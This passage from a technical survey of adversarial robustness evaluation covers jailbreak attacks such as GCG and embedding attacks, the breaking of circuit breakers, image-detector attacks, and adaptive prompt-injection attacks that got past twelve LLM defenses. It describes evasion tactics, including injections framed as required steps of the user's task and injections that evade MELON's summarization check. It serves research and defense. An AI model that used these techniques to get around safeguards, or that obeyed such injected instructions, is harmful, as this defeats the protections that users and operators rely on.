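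Both happen in practice. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) show that in one case GCG raised the probability of the opening above 60% on Google's Gemma 1.1 7B, but the model then gave a harmless answer. They also found responses that refused in the first few sentences and then answered anyway.

In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) hand-labeled the results of 800 GCG attacks on four models. Where the attack reached a lower loss, the models refused outright less often but gave more answers that were incomplete, off topic or sarcastic, so the attack's failure rate stayed above 80%. To rule out weak search as the cause, the researchers wrote the opening the attack tries to elicit into the model's response and let the model continue. This brings the loss to zero without any search, but most of the failures remained.

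A fixed opening can also be needlessly hard to elicit. Llama 3 tends to start its answers with "Here", and replacing "Sure, here" with "Here" in the target lowered the loss and made the attack succeed more often. For each model, Zhu and colleagues then chose openings that the model was fairly likely to produce and that usually led to a full answer. With these targets, GCG's success rate on Llama 3 rose from 16% to 70%, and to 80% when the attack could write the whole prompt.

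Geisler and colleagues replaced the fixed opening altogether. Their attack generates a few responses at each step and has a judge score how harmful each one is. It then looks for a prompt that makes the higher-scoring responses more likely and the others less likely. With the rest of GCG nearly unchanged, the success rate rose from 35% to 73% on Llama 3 8B and from 32% to 56% on Llama 2 7B. However, the judge that guided the attack also scored the results, so the attack may have exploited the judge's mistakes. A version based on PGD used a different judge for guidance and gained less, rising from 57% to 69% on Llama 3 and from 17% to 22% on Llama 2.

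The loss can also leave out part of the defense. JBShield is a detector that flags a prompt only if the model's internal activity scores high both for harmful content and for signs of a jailbreak. Its developers reported that GCG-based attacks never succeeded against it in some settings. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) added terms to GCG's loss that reward a low score for harmful content and suppress the model's internal signal to refuse. The attack's success rate then averaged 46.2% across five configurations.

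### Settings that change the result

A tester can also weaken the search by accident. Llama 2 begins every response with a whitespace token that disappears when the text is displayed. If the target opening omits this token, the search must also overcome the model's strong tendency to produce it. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG both ways on 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. After 250 steps, the attack had succeeded on 91% of them with the token and 63% without it. The mistake produces no error message, so a tester who made it would mistake the 28-point drop in attack success for robustness.

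Their other experiment, on Llama 3.1 8B, varied settings that careful researchers might choose differently. The reference setup gave a success rate of 77%.

| Change from the reference setup | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Default conversation format from the Hugging Face software library | 85% |
| Looser filter on which tokens the attack may use | 78% |
| Characters outside the basic English set allowed | 73% |
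| Model weights rounded to 8-bit integers | 71% |
| System message left out | 47% |

With 100 requests, a gap of a few points could be chance, but the 14-point gap between 71% and 85% is harder to explain that way. Published attacks often differ by 14 points or less.

Some implementation errors make a model look less safe than it is. GCG changes tokens directly, and it can produce token sequences that no typed text would produce, because the software that splits text into tokens would split the same text differently. Beyer and colleagues found that widely used versions of GCG often fail to exclude such sequences, so their results can include attacks that no user could send.

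### Circuit breakers

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) presents the clearest example of a language model defense that looked much stronger than it was. Andy Zou and two other developers of GCG helped create the defense, which was designed to stop a model from completing harmful answers, whatever prompt led to them.

They start from a finished model and train a small set of added weights on two collections of text. On harmful text, training reduces

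$$L_s = \max\big(0, \cos(h_{\text{old}}, h_{\text{new}})\big),$$

where $h_{\text{old}}$ and $h_{\text{new}}$ are the internal activations of the original and the modified model. A cosine of 1 means that they point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are orthogonal. On ordinary conversations and refusals, training reduces the distance $L_r = \|h_{\text{old}} - h_{\text{new}}\|_2$, which keeps the model's normal behavior intact. A modified model that begins a harmful answer should therefore lose the internal state it needs to continue, and it often lapses into incoherent text. Zou and colleagues argued that this makes the defense independent of the attack, since every successful jailbreak has to pass through such a state.

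Their results looked excellent. Average attack success on Llama 3 8B fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, with almost no loss on tests of general ability. The table gives some of their results. PAIR is a black-box attack in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request. The embedding attack optimizes the numbers the model takes as input in place of tokens, and these need not match any real token.

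| Model | Plain request | GCG | PAIR | Embedding attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ordinary version | 57.8% | 88.7% | 69.5% | 92.1% |
| Mistral-based R2D2, trained against GCG | 16.5% | 7.8% | 59.9% | 46.3% |
| Mistral 7B with circuit breakers | 4.9% | 11.2% | 23.3% | 15.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary version | 12.4% | 44.5% | 18.7% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 1.2% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 9.6% |

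The embedding attack was the most important test. Its inputs are continuous, so the attacker doesn't have to jump between tokens, and an attacker with this much freedom should be very hard to stop.

Schwinn and Geisler reran the original attack in 2024 with three changes. It was very sensitive to its step size, so they used only the sign of the gradient, as PGD does, which makes the step independent of the gradient's size. They also started the search from a different point. These two changes required no extra computation and raised success from 15.7% to 57.2% on Mistral and from 9.6% to 51.7% on Llama 3. When they also generated several responses per attack instead of one, success reached 100% on both models, even though they had not tuned any settings.

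The last jump may be overstated, because more responses give the judge more chances to make a mistake, and Beyer and colleagues cite evidence that judges wrongly report success more often on circuit-breaker models than on others. The rise to more than 50% came from ordinary adjustments to the optimizer, not from extra responses, so the original low figures were mostly due to a badly configured attack.

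An embedding attack requires access to the model's weights, and Zou and colleagues called it unrealistically strong. Attacks that use real tokens have succeeded less often, though still far more often than GCG did at first. Geisler and colleagues measured success rates of 2% with the usual loss and 23% with their own. They reached 50% when they steered the search toward harmful answers that the ordinary Llama 3 had already given. That figure covers only requests where the attack had worked on the ordinary model. The defense therefore makes successful prompts harder to find, but by a much smaller factor than the first results suggested.

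Part of the explanation may be that GCG was optimizing for a response opening that the defended model would hardly ever use. In *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, Thompson and Sklar tried other openings and found one that worked on their fourth attempt. A commenter objected that they had chosen and tested the opening on the same single example, and that developers could easily train against alternatives. Another commenter replied that one failure is informative when the claim concerns the worst case. That is true, but one failure does not measure how much extra work the defense causes an attacker.

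Beyer and colleagues tested the opening on a harmless request for a blog post. Among 25 models, the opening was least natural for the circuit-breaker version of Llama 3, which they attribute to similar openings in that model's training data. But the ordinary Llama 3 came next, so much of this effect probably predates the defense.

### The five warning signs applied to text

The warning signs rest on the principle that giving an attacker more options should never make an attack less successful. This holds for text too, but weak search or a bad loss can produce results that violate the principle even when no defense interferes with the gradients.

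**One-step attacks beat iterative ones.** GCG has no natural one-step version, but a tester can compare it with no attack at all. R2D2 complied with 16.5% of plain requests and 7.8% of those with a GCG suffix. An attacker could leave the suffix off, so the lower figure is weak evidence of R2D2's robustness. The comparison is less useful when a suffix is tested on a model other than the one it was built on. Zou and colleagues found that success on other models rose during the first half of a run and then declined, because the suffix had become too specialized.

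**Black-box attacks beat white-box ones.** This remains the most useful sign, provided that the tester also checks the undefended model. PAIR can find rewordings that a suffix attack cannot, so it may sometimes do better even when the white-box attack is working properly. But GCG did better than PAIR on the undefended versions of Mistral and Llama 3, and worse on all three defended models in the table. PAIR, which has no access to the weights, even beat the embedding attack on R2D2 and on Mistral with circuit breakers. The original results therefore already contained evidence that the white-box attacks were failing. Later, *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* reported 25% success against circuit breakers with a transferred attack, compared with 2.5% for white-box GCG.

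**Random search succeeds where gradient attacks fail.** This is a serious symptom for images but close to normal for text. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, combined a handwritten prompt template with random changes to a suffix and reached 100% attack success on a long list of models, including R2D2 and several with no special defense. Some of that success came from the template. Geisler and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison on Llama 3. Using the gradient to propose swaps always worked better than proposing them at random when the rule for choosing among them stayed the same. But random swaps chosen with their new loss beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin. So when random search beats a gradient attack on text, it suggests that the gradient attack is weak but doesn't show that the defense made it weak.

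**A larger limit does not raise success.** Text has no norm ball, but a tester can lengthen the suffix or allow more steps. Zhu and colleagues found that longer suffixes helped only with their improved targets. With the usual target opening, the attack used the extra length to make the model say something that did not lead to a harmful answer. This warning sign still works for text, where it mainly indicates a bad loss.

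An attack that can change an image without limit should fool a classifier every time, because it can swap in a different picture, so a success rate below 100% means the attack is faulty. Schwinn and colleagues argue that this check no longer works for language models, because automated attacks with no limit on the prompt often fail even against undefended models, and people still do better by hand. Nothing as simple as swapping the picture guarantees that some prompt will extract a given harmful answer, so failed attacks could be due to either a weak search or the model's resistance.

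Embedding attacks restore much of the check. An attacker who controls 20 embeddings in Llama 3 8B can adjust about 82,000 numbers continuously, and the improved attack succeeded every time on two models built to resist it. A tester who gets a result like the original 9.6% should therefore suspect the attack first. There is still no proof that 100% is always attainable, and the check requires access to the weights. Typed prompts use only a tiny fraction of the possible embeddings, so resistance to every embedding attack would imply resistance to typed prompts of the same length, but a successful embedding attack does not show that any typed prompt would work.

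Schwinn and colleagues propose a test that avoids this uncertainty. A developer trains a model to withhold a key unless it receives a particular hidden input. The tester knows a successful prompt exists, so if the attack does not find one, the search failed.

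## Attacks designed for the defense, in vision

A defense can stop standard attacks without changing any gradients. Suppose a developer adds a detector that rejects suspicious pictures. PGD still fools the classifier, but the detector may reject the altered picture. An attacker who knows about the detector will look for a picture that fools both the classifier and the detector. This is an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the particular defense it has to defeat.

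An adaptive attack is designed for the specific defense it targets, so a strong attack isn't necessarily adaptive. PGD with a thousand steps and many restarts is strong against an ordinary classifier, but its loss has no term for a detector, so extra steps do nothing to avoid detection. White-box access isn't enough either, because an attacker can have the weights and use them poorly. In slides for a talk on their 2020 work, Tramèr and colleagues counted the tests that developers had run on the seven defenses with obfuscated gradients from 2018. All seven had faced white-box attacks, but only two had faced adaptive ones. An attacker who knows how a defense works can design an adaptive attack even without seeing its weights. Reusing an attack that broke an earlier defense is risky, because that attack was adapted to the earlier defense and not the new one.

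Kerckhoffs' principle is why we assume that the attacker knows the design. The principle still allows some secrets. Cryptographers, for example, publish their algorithms and hide only the keys. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret in a classifier defense only if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker can't work it out by sending queries. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet both conditions, but a fixed list of random numbers added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

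### Ten detectors

By 2017, most attempts to classify adversarial examples correctly had failed, and several groups were trying to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such methods from the first seven papers on the subject. They considered attackers with three levels of knowledge:

- A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that there is a detector and attacks the plain classifier.
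- A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and its weights.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but has neither its weights nor the exact training data.

Their attack has no fixed limit on the size of the change. It looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier choose a target label $t$:

$$\min_{x'}\; \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,\ell(x'), \qquad \ell(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big).$$

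$Z_i$ is the classifier's raw score for label $i$, before it converts the scores to probabilities. The loss falls as the target label's score rises relative to the highest score among the other labels, and stops falling once the target's score is higher by $\kappa$. A binary search sets the constant $c$, which balances the two terms. Because such an attack should nearly always succeed eventually, a defense has to be judged by how much it increases the size of the change needed to fool the classifier.

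To attack a classifier and a separate detector together, Carlini and Wagner combined them into one function with an extra label, "adversarial". If the classifier has $N$ labels and the detector's score $Z_D$ is positive when it raises an alarm, the extra label gets the score

$$G(x)_{N+1} = \big(Z_D(x) + 1\big)\,\max_j Z_j(x),$$

and the other labels keep their own scores. Suppose the classifier's highest score is 10. If the detector gives 0.3, the extra label scores 13 and wins. If it gives −0.2, the extra label scores 8 and loses. Any attack that makes $G$ choose an ordinary wrong label has therefore fooled both networks, and the standard attack can run on $G$ unchanged.

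The table shows how the ten methods did. Principal components are the directions in which a set of pictures varies, ordered from most to least variation. Dropout switches off neurons at random.

| Method | Strong attack that ignores the detector | Attack designed for the method |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" label in the classifier | 98.5% caught on MNIST | Always worked, with changes 10% larger |
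| Separate network that inspects the picture | 98% caught on MNIST | Always worked, with changes about 10% larger |
| Separate network that inspects inner layers | 81% caught on CIFAR-10, with 28% false alarms | Worked, with changes 34% larger but still invisible |
| Principal components of the picture | Caught on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Worked on MNIST |
| Classifier limited to the main components | Not reported | Easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
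| Principal components of inner layers | 62% caught on MNIST, with 37% false alarms | Not needed |
| Statistical comparison of whole sets of pictures | Missed a set of 100 on MNIST and 10,000 on CIFAR-10 | Not needed |
| Similarity to training pictures in the last hidden layer | Caught on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Worked on MNIST, with changes 86% larger |
| Disagreement between runs with dropout | 75% caught on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% success, with changes 80% larger on MNIST and five times larger on CIFAR-10 |
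| Blurring the picture before classification | 80% of low-confidence attacks undone | Worked, with changes no larger than before |

Several methods failed even against attacks that weren't designed to evade them. Their developers had mostly tested them on older, weaker attacks. For example, the network that inspects inner layers caught 99% of those older attacks.

The detector based on principal components relied on a quirk of MNIST. MNIST digits are centered in a blank frame, so the border pixels are almost always zero, and the last components consist mainly of those pixels. Ordinary attacks change the border pixels slightly, and the detector responded to those changes. An attacker can evade it by leaving the border unchanged, and it can't use this quirk on CIFAR-10, whose images have no blank frame.

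Hiding the weights gave little protection. Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, trained one copy of the first method on each half, and attacked one copy using only the weights of the other. The attack worked 98% of the time, with changes only 4% larger than the same procedure needed on undefended networks.

Dropout was the hardest to beat. The detector runs the network about 30 times with different neurons switched off, and raises an alarm if the answers vary too much. Carlini and Wagner first put this measure of variation into $G$, as they had done with other detectors, and the defense still caught 60% of the attacks. The trouble was that the detector computes the variation from probabilities, which range over several orders of magnitude, so no value of $c$ suited the whole search. They then dropped the detector from the loss altogether. They sampled several copies of the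 network, each with its own fixed set of neurons switched off, and minimized the sum of the copies' losses:

$$\ell'(x') = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell_{Z^{(k)}}(x').$$

If every copy used in the attack confidently gives the same wrong label, other random copies will probably agree, leaving no disagreement to detect. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. Carlini and Wagner still called dropout the only one of the ten methods they had not completely broken, because fooling it required much larger changes to the image, although these changes were still invisible on CIFAR-10.

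### The 2019 guidelines

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* made adaptive attacks the center of any test. There, Carlini and colleagues say there is no justification for studying an attacker who does not know about the defense. Carlini and Wagner had included such an attacker in earlier work, but only to show that some detectors failed even when the attacker did not know about them. They later regretted not saying so explicitly, and they discourage others from citing that work to justify such tests.

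The guidelines also include a long checklist, in which every item would have exposed an error in some published evaluation. Besides the warning signs of obfuscated gradients, it includes these checks:

| Check | Error it can catch |
|---|---|
| Double the number of steps and see whether success rises | The tester stopped the attack too early |
| Fix a random defense to a single random draw, which the attack should defeat | The attack is failing for some reason other than the randomness |
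| Remove the defense but keep the other changes to the network | Some incidental change is blocking the attack |
| Try any new attack on a defense already known to be broken | The new attack does not work on anything |
| Use attacks that differ from the one used in training | The defense has been fitted to one attack |
| Report accuracy on unaltered pictures, and a detector's false alarms at each threshold | The defense gains robustness by rejecting or mislabeling ordinary pictures |

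Some of these checks take little compute. Carlini and colleagues note that almost any real attacker who can run 100 steps of gradient descent can also run 1,000, so a defender has no good reason to stop at 100. They also warn against padding a test with near-duplicate attacks. The basic iterative method, an older attack, differs from PGD mainly in starting from the original picture instead of a random point, so running both adds little.

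Under the guidelines, defenders should publish their threat model, their source code, the exact trained weights they tested, and every setting of their attacks. They should also provide a one-line command that runs the whole defense on a given image. Without published code, attackers have had to rebuild defenses before testing them. Carlini and Wagner did this for seven of the ten detection methods in 2017, because they could not get the code even after asking. The team that broke the 2018 defenses spent five times as long rebuilding defenses as attacking them.

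Carlini and colleagues say that meeting every item on their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient for a defense to be sound. A worthless defense could pass every item, and adversarial training, one of the strongest defenses at the time, does not meet all of them. Because the list records past mistakes, a new kind of defense can fail in a way it doesn't cover. The more general advice is to ask why existing attacks fail on the defense, and then to build an attack that succeeds.

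### Thirteen more defenses

Many developers took this advice, at least in part. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defenses that had appeared at three leading machine learning conferences and had public code. According to their slides, the developers of nine had tried adaptive attacks, compared with none of the ten in 2017. All thirteen still failed. Carlini recalls in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (2020) that the work took four people two months, or less than three weeks of one person's time per defense.

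Tramèr and colleagues chose the defenses to illustrate different strategies rather than at random, so the failure of all thirteen can't be used to estimate how often published defenses fail. It is better evidence about developers' own adaptive testing, which had missed the problem in nine cases.

The attacks were mostly simple. Tramèr and colleagues advise starting with ordinary gradient descent on the whole defense and adding to it only to fix a problem the attacker has found. Each extra term in a loss needs a weight to balance it against the others, and a bad weight can make the search fail even when adversarial examples are plentiful. For the k-Winners-Take-All network, for instance, the only important addition to gradient descent was averaging the loss over nearby pictures.

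They also stress that the loss should be consistent, meaning that a better value should bring the attack closer to success. Losses that add up several aims often aren't. Suppose an attacker tries to maximize the classifier's loss minus the detector's alarm score, and the detector rejects any picture with an alarm score above 1. Both pictures below already get a wrong label:

| Picture | Classifier's loss | Alarm score | Total | Total if the classifier's loss counts only up to 4 |
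|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The detector rejects A and accepts B, so B is the successful attack. But A has the higher total, so the search will keep raising the classifier's confidence in the wrong label for pictures like A without getting them past the detector. Capping the classifier's loss once the label is wrong gives B the higher total. The constant $\kappa$ in Carlini and Wagner's loss similarly caps confidence.

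Another recurring step is to find the component that the defense depends on. A defense may combine several mechanisms, and an attack that targets all of them is hard to optimize. Often only one or two provide most of the protection, so the attacker can concentrate on those. The MNIST detector from 2017 is an extreme case, since its detections depended entirely on the border pixels.

### The Odds are Odd

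One of the thirteen shows in detail how a defender's adaptive test can go wrong. In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) proposed a detector based on the idea that adversarial changes are fragile. If someone alters a picture of a cat so that a classifier calls it a dog, adding a little random noise should partly undo the alteration and move the scores back toward "cat". Adding noise to an unaltered picture should not move the scores in any particular direction.

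Let $p$ be the label that the classifier gives to picture $x$, and let $d_j(x) = Z_j(x) - Z_p(x)$ be the gap between the score of another label $j$ and the score of $p$. The gap is negative because $p$ has the highest score. The detector measures how much random noise $\eta$ raises it on average:

$$T_j(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[d_j(x+\eta)\big] - d_j(x).$$

It then rescales $T_j$ by the mean and spread measured on natural pictures, separately for each pair of labels, and flags the input if the result exceeds a threshold for any $j$.

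The statistic is the gap with noise minus the gap without it, and standard attacks tend to make one or the other abnormal. Some invented numbers show how:

| Picture | Gap without noise | Average gap with noise | $T_j$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural dog, compared with "cat" | −8 | −7 | 1 |
| Altered cat that barely passes for a dog | −1 | 3 | 4 |
| Altered cat that the classifier confidently calls a dog | −40 | −30 | 10 |

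An attack that stops as soon as the label changes leaves the picture close to the boundary, so noise pushes it back across and the gap with noise becomes too high. An attacker might instead aim for higher confidence, but this makes the gap without noise far lower than any natural picture's, so even a modest relative loss of confidence under noise produces a large $T_j$.

On its best network, the detector caught 99.1% of ordinary PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit, with false alarms on 0.2% of natural pictures. Roth and colleagues then tested an attacker who knew about the defense and averaged the loss over 100 noisy copies of each picture, so that the wrong label would survive the noise. The detector still caught 71.4% of these attacks, with 4.5% false alarms, and they concluded that even such an attacker could not evade it.

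Roth and colleagues had borrowed this attack from Carlini and Wagner's work on dropout. They cited that work as showing that the attack was optimal against randomized defenses, but it had shown only that the attack worked on one such defense. The dropout detector flags inputs on which random runs disagree, so an attack that makes all the runs agree evades it. Roth and colleagues' detector instead compares the scores with and without noise. Averaging the loss makes the wrong label win in both cases, but it does not push the difference between the scores to look natural. Roth and colleagues also tried gradients taken through the detector's own statistic and found that the borrowed attack worked better.

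Tramèr and colleagues changed the goal of the search. They took a natural picture from another class, with scores $Z(x_t)$, and looked for a permitted change to $x$ that would reproduce them:

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \|Z(x') - Z(x_t)\|_2^2.$$

If a picture produces the same scores as a natural image of a dog, the classifier labels it "dog" with confidence that is neither too low nor too high. The attacker can therefore target both the classifier and the detector by matching those scores, without having to balance one against the other. This attack circumvented the defense.

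*Are Odds Really Odd?* (Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran, 2019) had already reported much the same weakness. The team computed the average scores of natural pictures in each class, with and without noise, then altered pictures so that their scores imitated both averages. They tested the detector at four noise levels, with thresholds that gave false alarms on 5% of natural pictures. It caught between 0% and 2.2% of their attacks, so it flagged the altered pictures less often than natural ones. In the same tests, it caught the attack that only averages over noise between 48.8% and 88.2% of the time.

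Hosseini and colleagues also tried to fix the method by training a small network to detect their imitations from the scores. It caught 62.7% of them, but an attack that included the new detector in its loss reduced this to 1.7%. After 25 rounds of attacking the detector and retraining it on the results, it caught 83.1% of the original imitations but only 2.9% of fresh adaptive attacks, again with 5% false alarms. A classifier can work well whether or not its scores respond to noise as the detector expects, so an attacker can alter that response.

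### Why the developers' own attacks failed

The developers who tested their defenses adaptively knew those defenses better than anyone, yet their attacks had faults that outsiders corrected within weeks. This is partly because developers hope that attacks will fail, so they may accept a failed attack as a result and stop there, while someone trying to break the defense treats the failure as a bug and looks for its cause.

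Carlini and Wagner's first attack on dropout was adaptive and white-box, and it included the detector in its loss, yet the defense caught 60% of the attempts. If they had stopped there, they could have reported a 60% detection rate against an attacker with full knowledge. The later 71.4% for "The Odds are Odd" was this kind of result. In both cases, the developers or testers had chosen a reasonable loss that turned out to be wrong for the defense, and readers could not have known this from the number alone.

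Carlini and colleagues therefore ask developers to switch from building to attacking once the defense is finished, and to try as hard as they can to break it. This probably helps, but a developer who believes that adversarial examples are inherently fragile under noise will tend to design attacks based on the same assumption. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues also recommend that other researchers re-evaluate a defense even when it has passed every test on their list. In 2019 they estimated that only one paper re-examined old defenses for every ten that proposed new ones.

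Tramèr and colleagues (2020) draw a stronger conclusion, that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need careful tuning to the defense. Their evidence is that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses. This is a good argument against relying on one fixed attack, however strong, but it doesn't support the claim for automation in general. A program might still be able to do what the four researchers did, which was to read a defense, form a hypothesis about its weak point and write a suitable attack. The task is easier to automate because a program can check whether an attack worked by measuring the classifier's accuracy on the altered pictures. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether language model agents can break published image defenses on their own, describes the task as hard but not intractable for the models of that time.

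## Attacks designed for the defense, in language models

Developers of language model defenses rarely ran even the kind of adaptive test that Roth and colleagues ran on their image detector. Many used a static test set, a fixed list of jailbreaks or injections that had worked on earlier models. Others ran GCG or another general-purpose attack without adapting it to the defense. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) judged this testing worse than the state of image research a decade earlier. They attacked twelve well-known defenses and got past all of them, succeeding most of the time against nearly every one.

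Nasr and colleagues published the work at USENIX Security, a computer security conference, in 2026. The team came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, and included Carlini and Tramèr, who had broken many of the image defenses.

### Four attacks with the same structure

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access because they split black-box attackers into two kinds. One kind sees the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs, and the other sees only the finished text. Attackers at every level have plenty of computing power, because the researchers wanted to know whether a defense works, not how much computing power it takes to break.

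All four of their attacks repeat the same loop:

1. Propose some candidate inputs.
2. Score them by running them against the defended model.
3. Select the most promising ones.
4. Update the way of proposing candidates, and start again.

GCG has this structure, since it uses the gradient to propose token swaps and then chooses among them by their true loss. The reinforcement-learning attack uses a second language model as the attacker and gives it the methods section of the paper that proposed the defense. The attacker writes an attack, receives the defended model's response and a score, and tries again, up to five times per session. After 32 sessions for each case, training adjusts the attacker's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

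The search attack involves no training. It keeps a pool of past attempts and shows some of them, with their results, to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which writes new variants. Another model rates each attempt from 1 to 10, because success or failure alone would not show which failed attempts came close. The search is limited to 800 queries. In the fourth attack, people go through the same loop by hand.

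Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they expected to work best against each defense. In practice, the choice of attack corresponded almost exactly to the benchmark. Eight defenses faced search and human attackers on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model uses tools such as email and a calendar for a user while the attacker hides instructions in the material the model reads. The other four faced reinforcement learning on other benchmarks. Only one of those four also faced a gradient attack, because the team considers gradient attacks on text unreliable.

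Later results support that judgment. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, adapted GCG and a black-box search to AgentDojo. On Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, the black-box search succeeded 45.2% of the time and GCG 24.1%, although only GCG had access to the weights. GCG did no worse when random proposals replaced its gradient.

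### Twelve defenses

Three of the defenses only change the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Both rely on the assumption that an injection works by distracting the model from the user's task. But a typical successful attack on sandwiching presented the attacker's task as a required step in the user's task, so reminding the model of the user's task did not help. The third defense, RPO, adds a prompt that its developers optimized against known jailbreaks. Attacks using reinforcement learning got past it on 98% of HarmBench requests, and GCG did so on 96%.

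Three other defenses train the model on examples of attacks. Circuit breakers disrupt the internal state behind a harmful answer, but reinforcement learning defeated them on every HarmBench request. StruQ trains a model to ignore instructions in the data it processes. Reinforcement learning also succeeded against it in every case, mostly by imitating system-level instructions. MetaSecAlign, a later defense of the same kind, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the search attack raised that rate to 96%.

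Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are filters meant to recognize an attack before it does harm. Many successful injections looked like routine office notes, and a filter can't block those without also blocking many real notes.

The last two defenses rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel prompts a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and rejects the text if the detector fails. The attack got around this by redefining the user's task instead of openly replacing it. For example, when the user wanted to know whether a text was positive or negative, the injection described spam detection and offered the text's sentiment as a clue. The detector did not flag the injections, and the protected model did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defense.

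MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a request to summarize the material. If both runs call the same tool, the material probably caused the call. Without any information about MELON, the search succeeded in 76% of cases on Llama 3.3 70B. When given MELON's design, the search soon found injections that take effect only when the model is not summarizing, and its success rate rose to 95%.

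The table shows the seven AgentDojo defenses that developers can add to any model. The fixed attack is a standard template that comes with the benchmark.

| Defense | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
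| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded, even without a defense. A developer who used only that attack on that model would have measured a 0% attack success rate for any defense, including one that did nothing.

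Nasr and colleagues mention success rates as low as 1% for the fixed attack against the prompting defenses, but on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting reduced the rate only from 30% to 28%. The 1% comes from combining Spotlighting with MetaSecAlign, which had already reduced the rate to 5% by itself. The contrast between 1% and more than 95% therefore exaggerates how well Spotlighting had performed against the fixed attack.

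PIGuard was the most resistant of the seven on Gemini, with an attack success rate of 71%. The search needed a median of 46 queries to break it, compared with 13 for the undefended model. But PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. A filter that blocks about half of legitimate work will also block some attacks, so it is unclear how much of PIGuard's resistance would remain if its developers tuned it to interfere less.

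### People against automated search

The human attackers competed in an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The contest had 40 challenges, covering ten models and five defenses, and participants beat all of them. They did not know the models' names or that a defense might be present, but they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked.

Nasr and colleagues compared people with the search attack on 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favors the people, because it sets the combined results of up to several hundred of them against a single run of one program. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The results are good evidence that a crowd finds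 attacks that one automated run misses, but weak evidence that a skilled person does better than the program.

The contest also shows that knowing someone got past a defense reveals little about the defense's effect. Participants got past both MELON and Spotlighting. On one task with a reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON cut the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%. On another task, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without Spotlighting and 43.7% with it, so Spotlighting apparently did not make success rarer there.

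An earlier study found a much larger gap between human and automated attacks. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced testers through Scale AI to jailbreak four defended versions of Llama 3 8B. For each of 240 HarmBench requests, up to three testers worked independently for at most 30 minutes each, using an ordinary chat window. A reviewer and then GPT-4o checked each apparent success. The researchers also ran six automated attacks, including GCG and PAIR, with default settings.

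| Defense | Best automated attack | Any of the six | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DeRTa | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| Cygnet | 0% (developers' tests) | Not tested | 70.4% |

The ranking of the defenses changed along with the attack success rates. Cygnet had looked stronger than circuit breakers against automated attacks, but people broke Cygnet more often than they broke circuit breakers. Successful jailbreaks took 13 to 17 minutes on average.

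Li and colleagues urge caution in comparing the columns, because people could send several messages in a conversation while the programs had to succeed with one. The study therefore can't separate the effect of human ingenuity from that of a longer conversation. The automated attacks were also weak. A year later, the reinforcement-learning attack broke circuit breakers on HarmBench every time, which suggests that much of the 43-point gap on that defense came from poor automation rather than from anything only a person could do.

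### How far the twelve results reach

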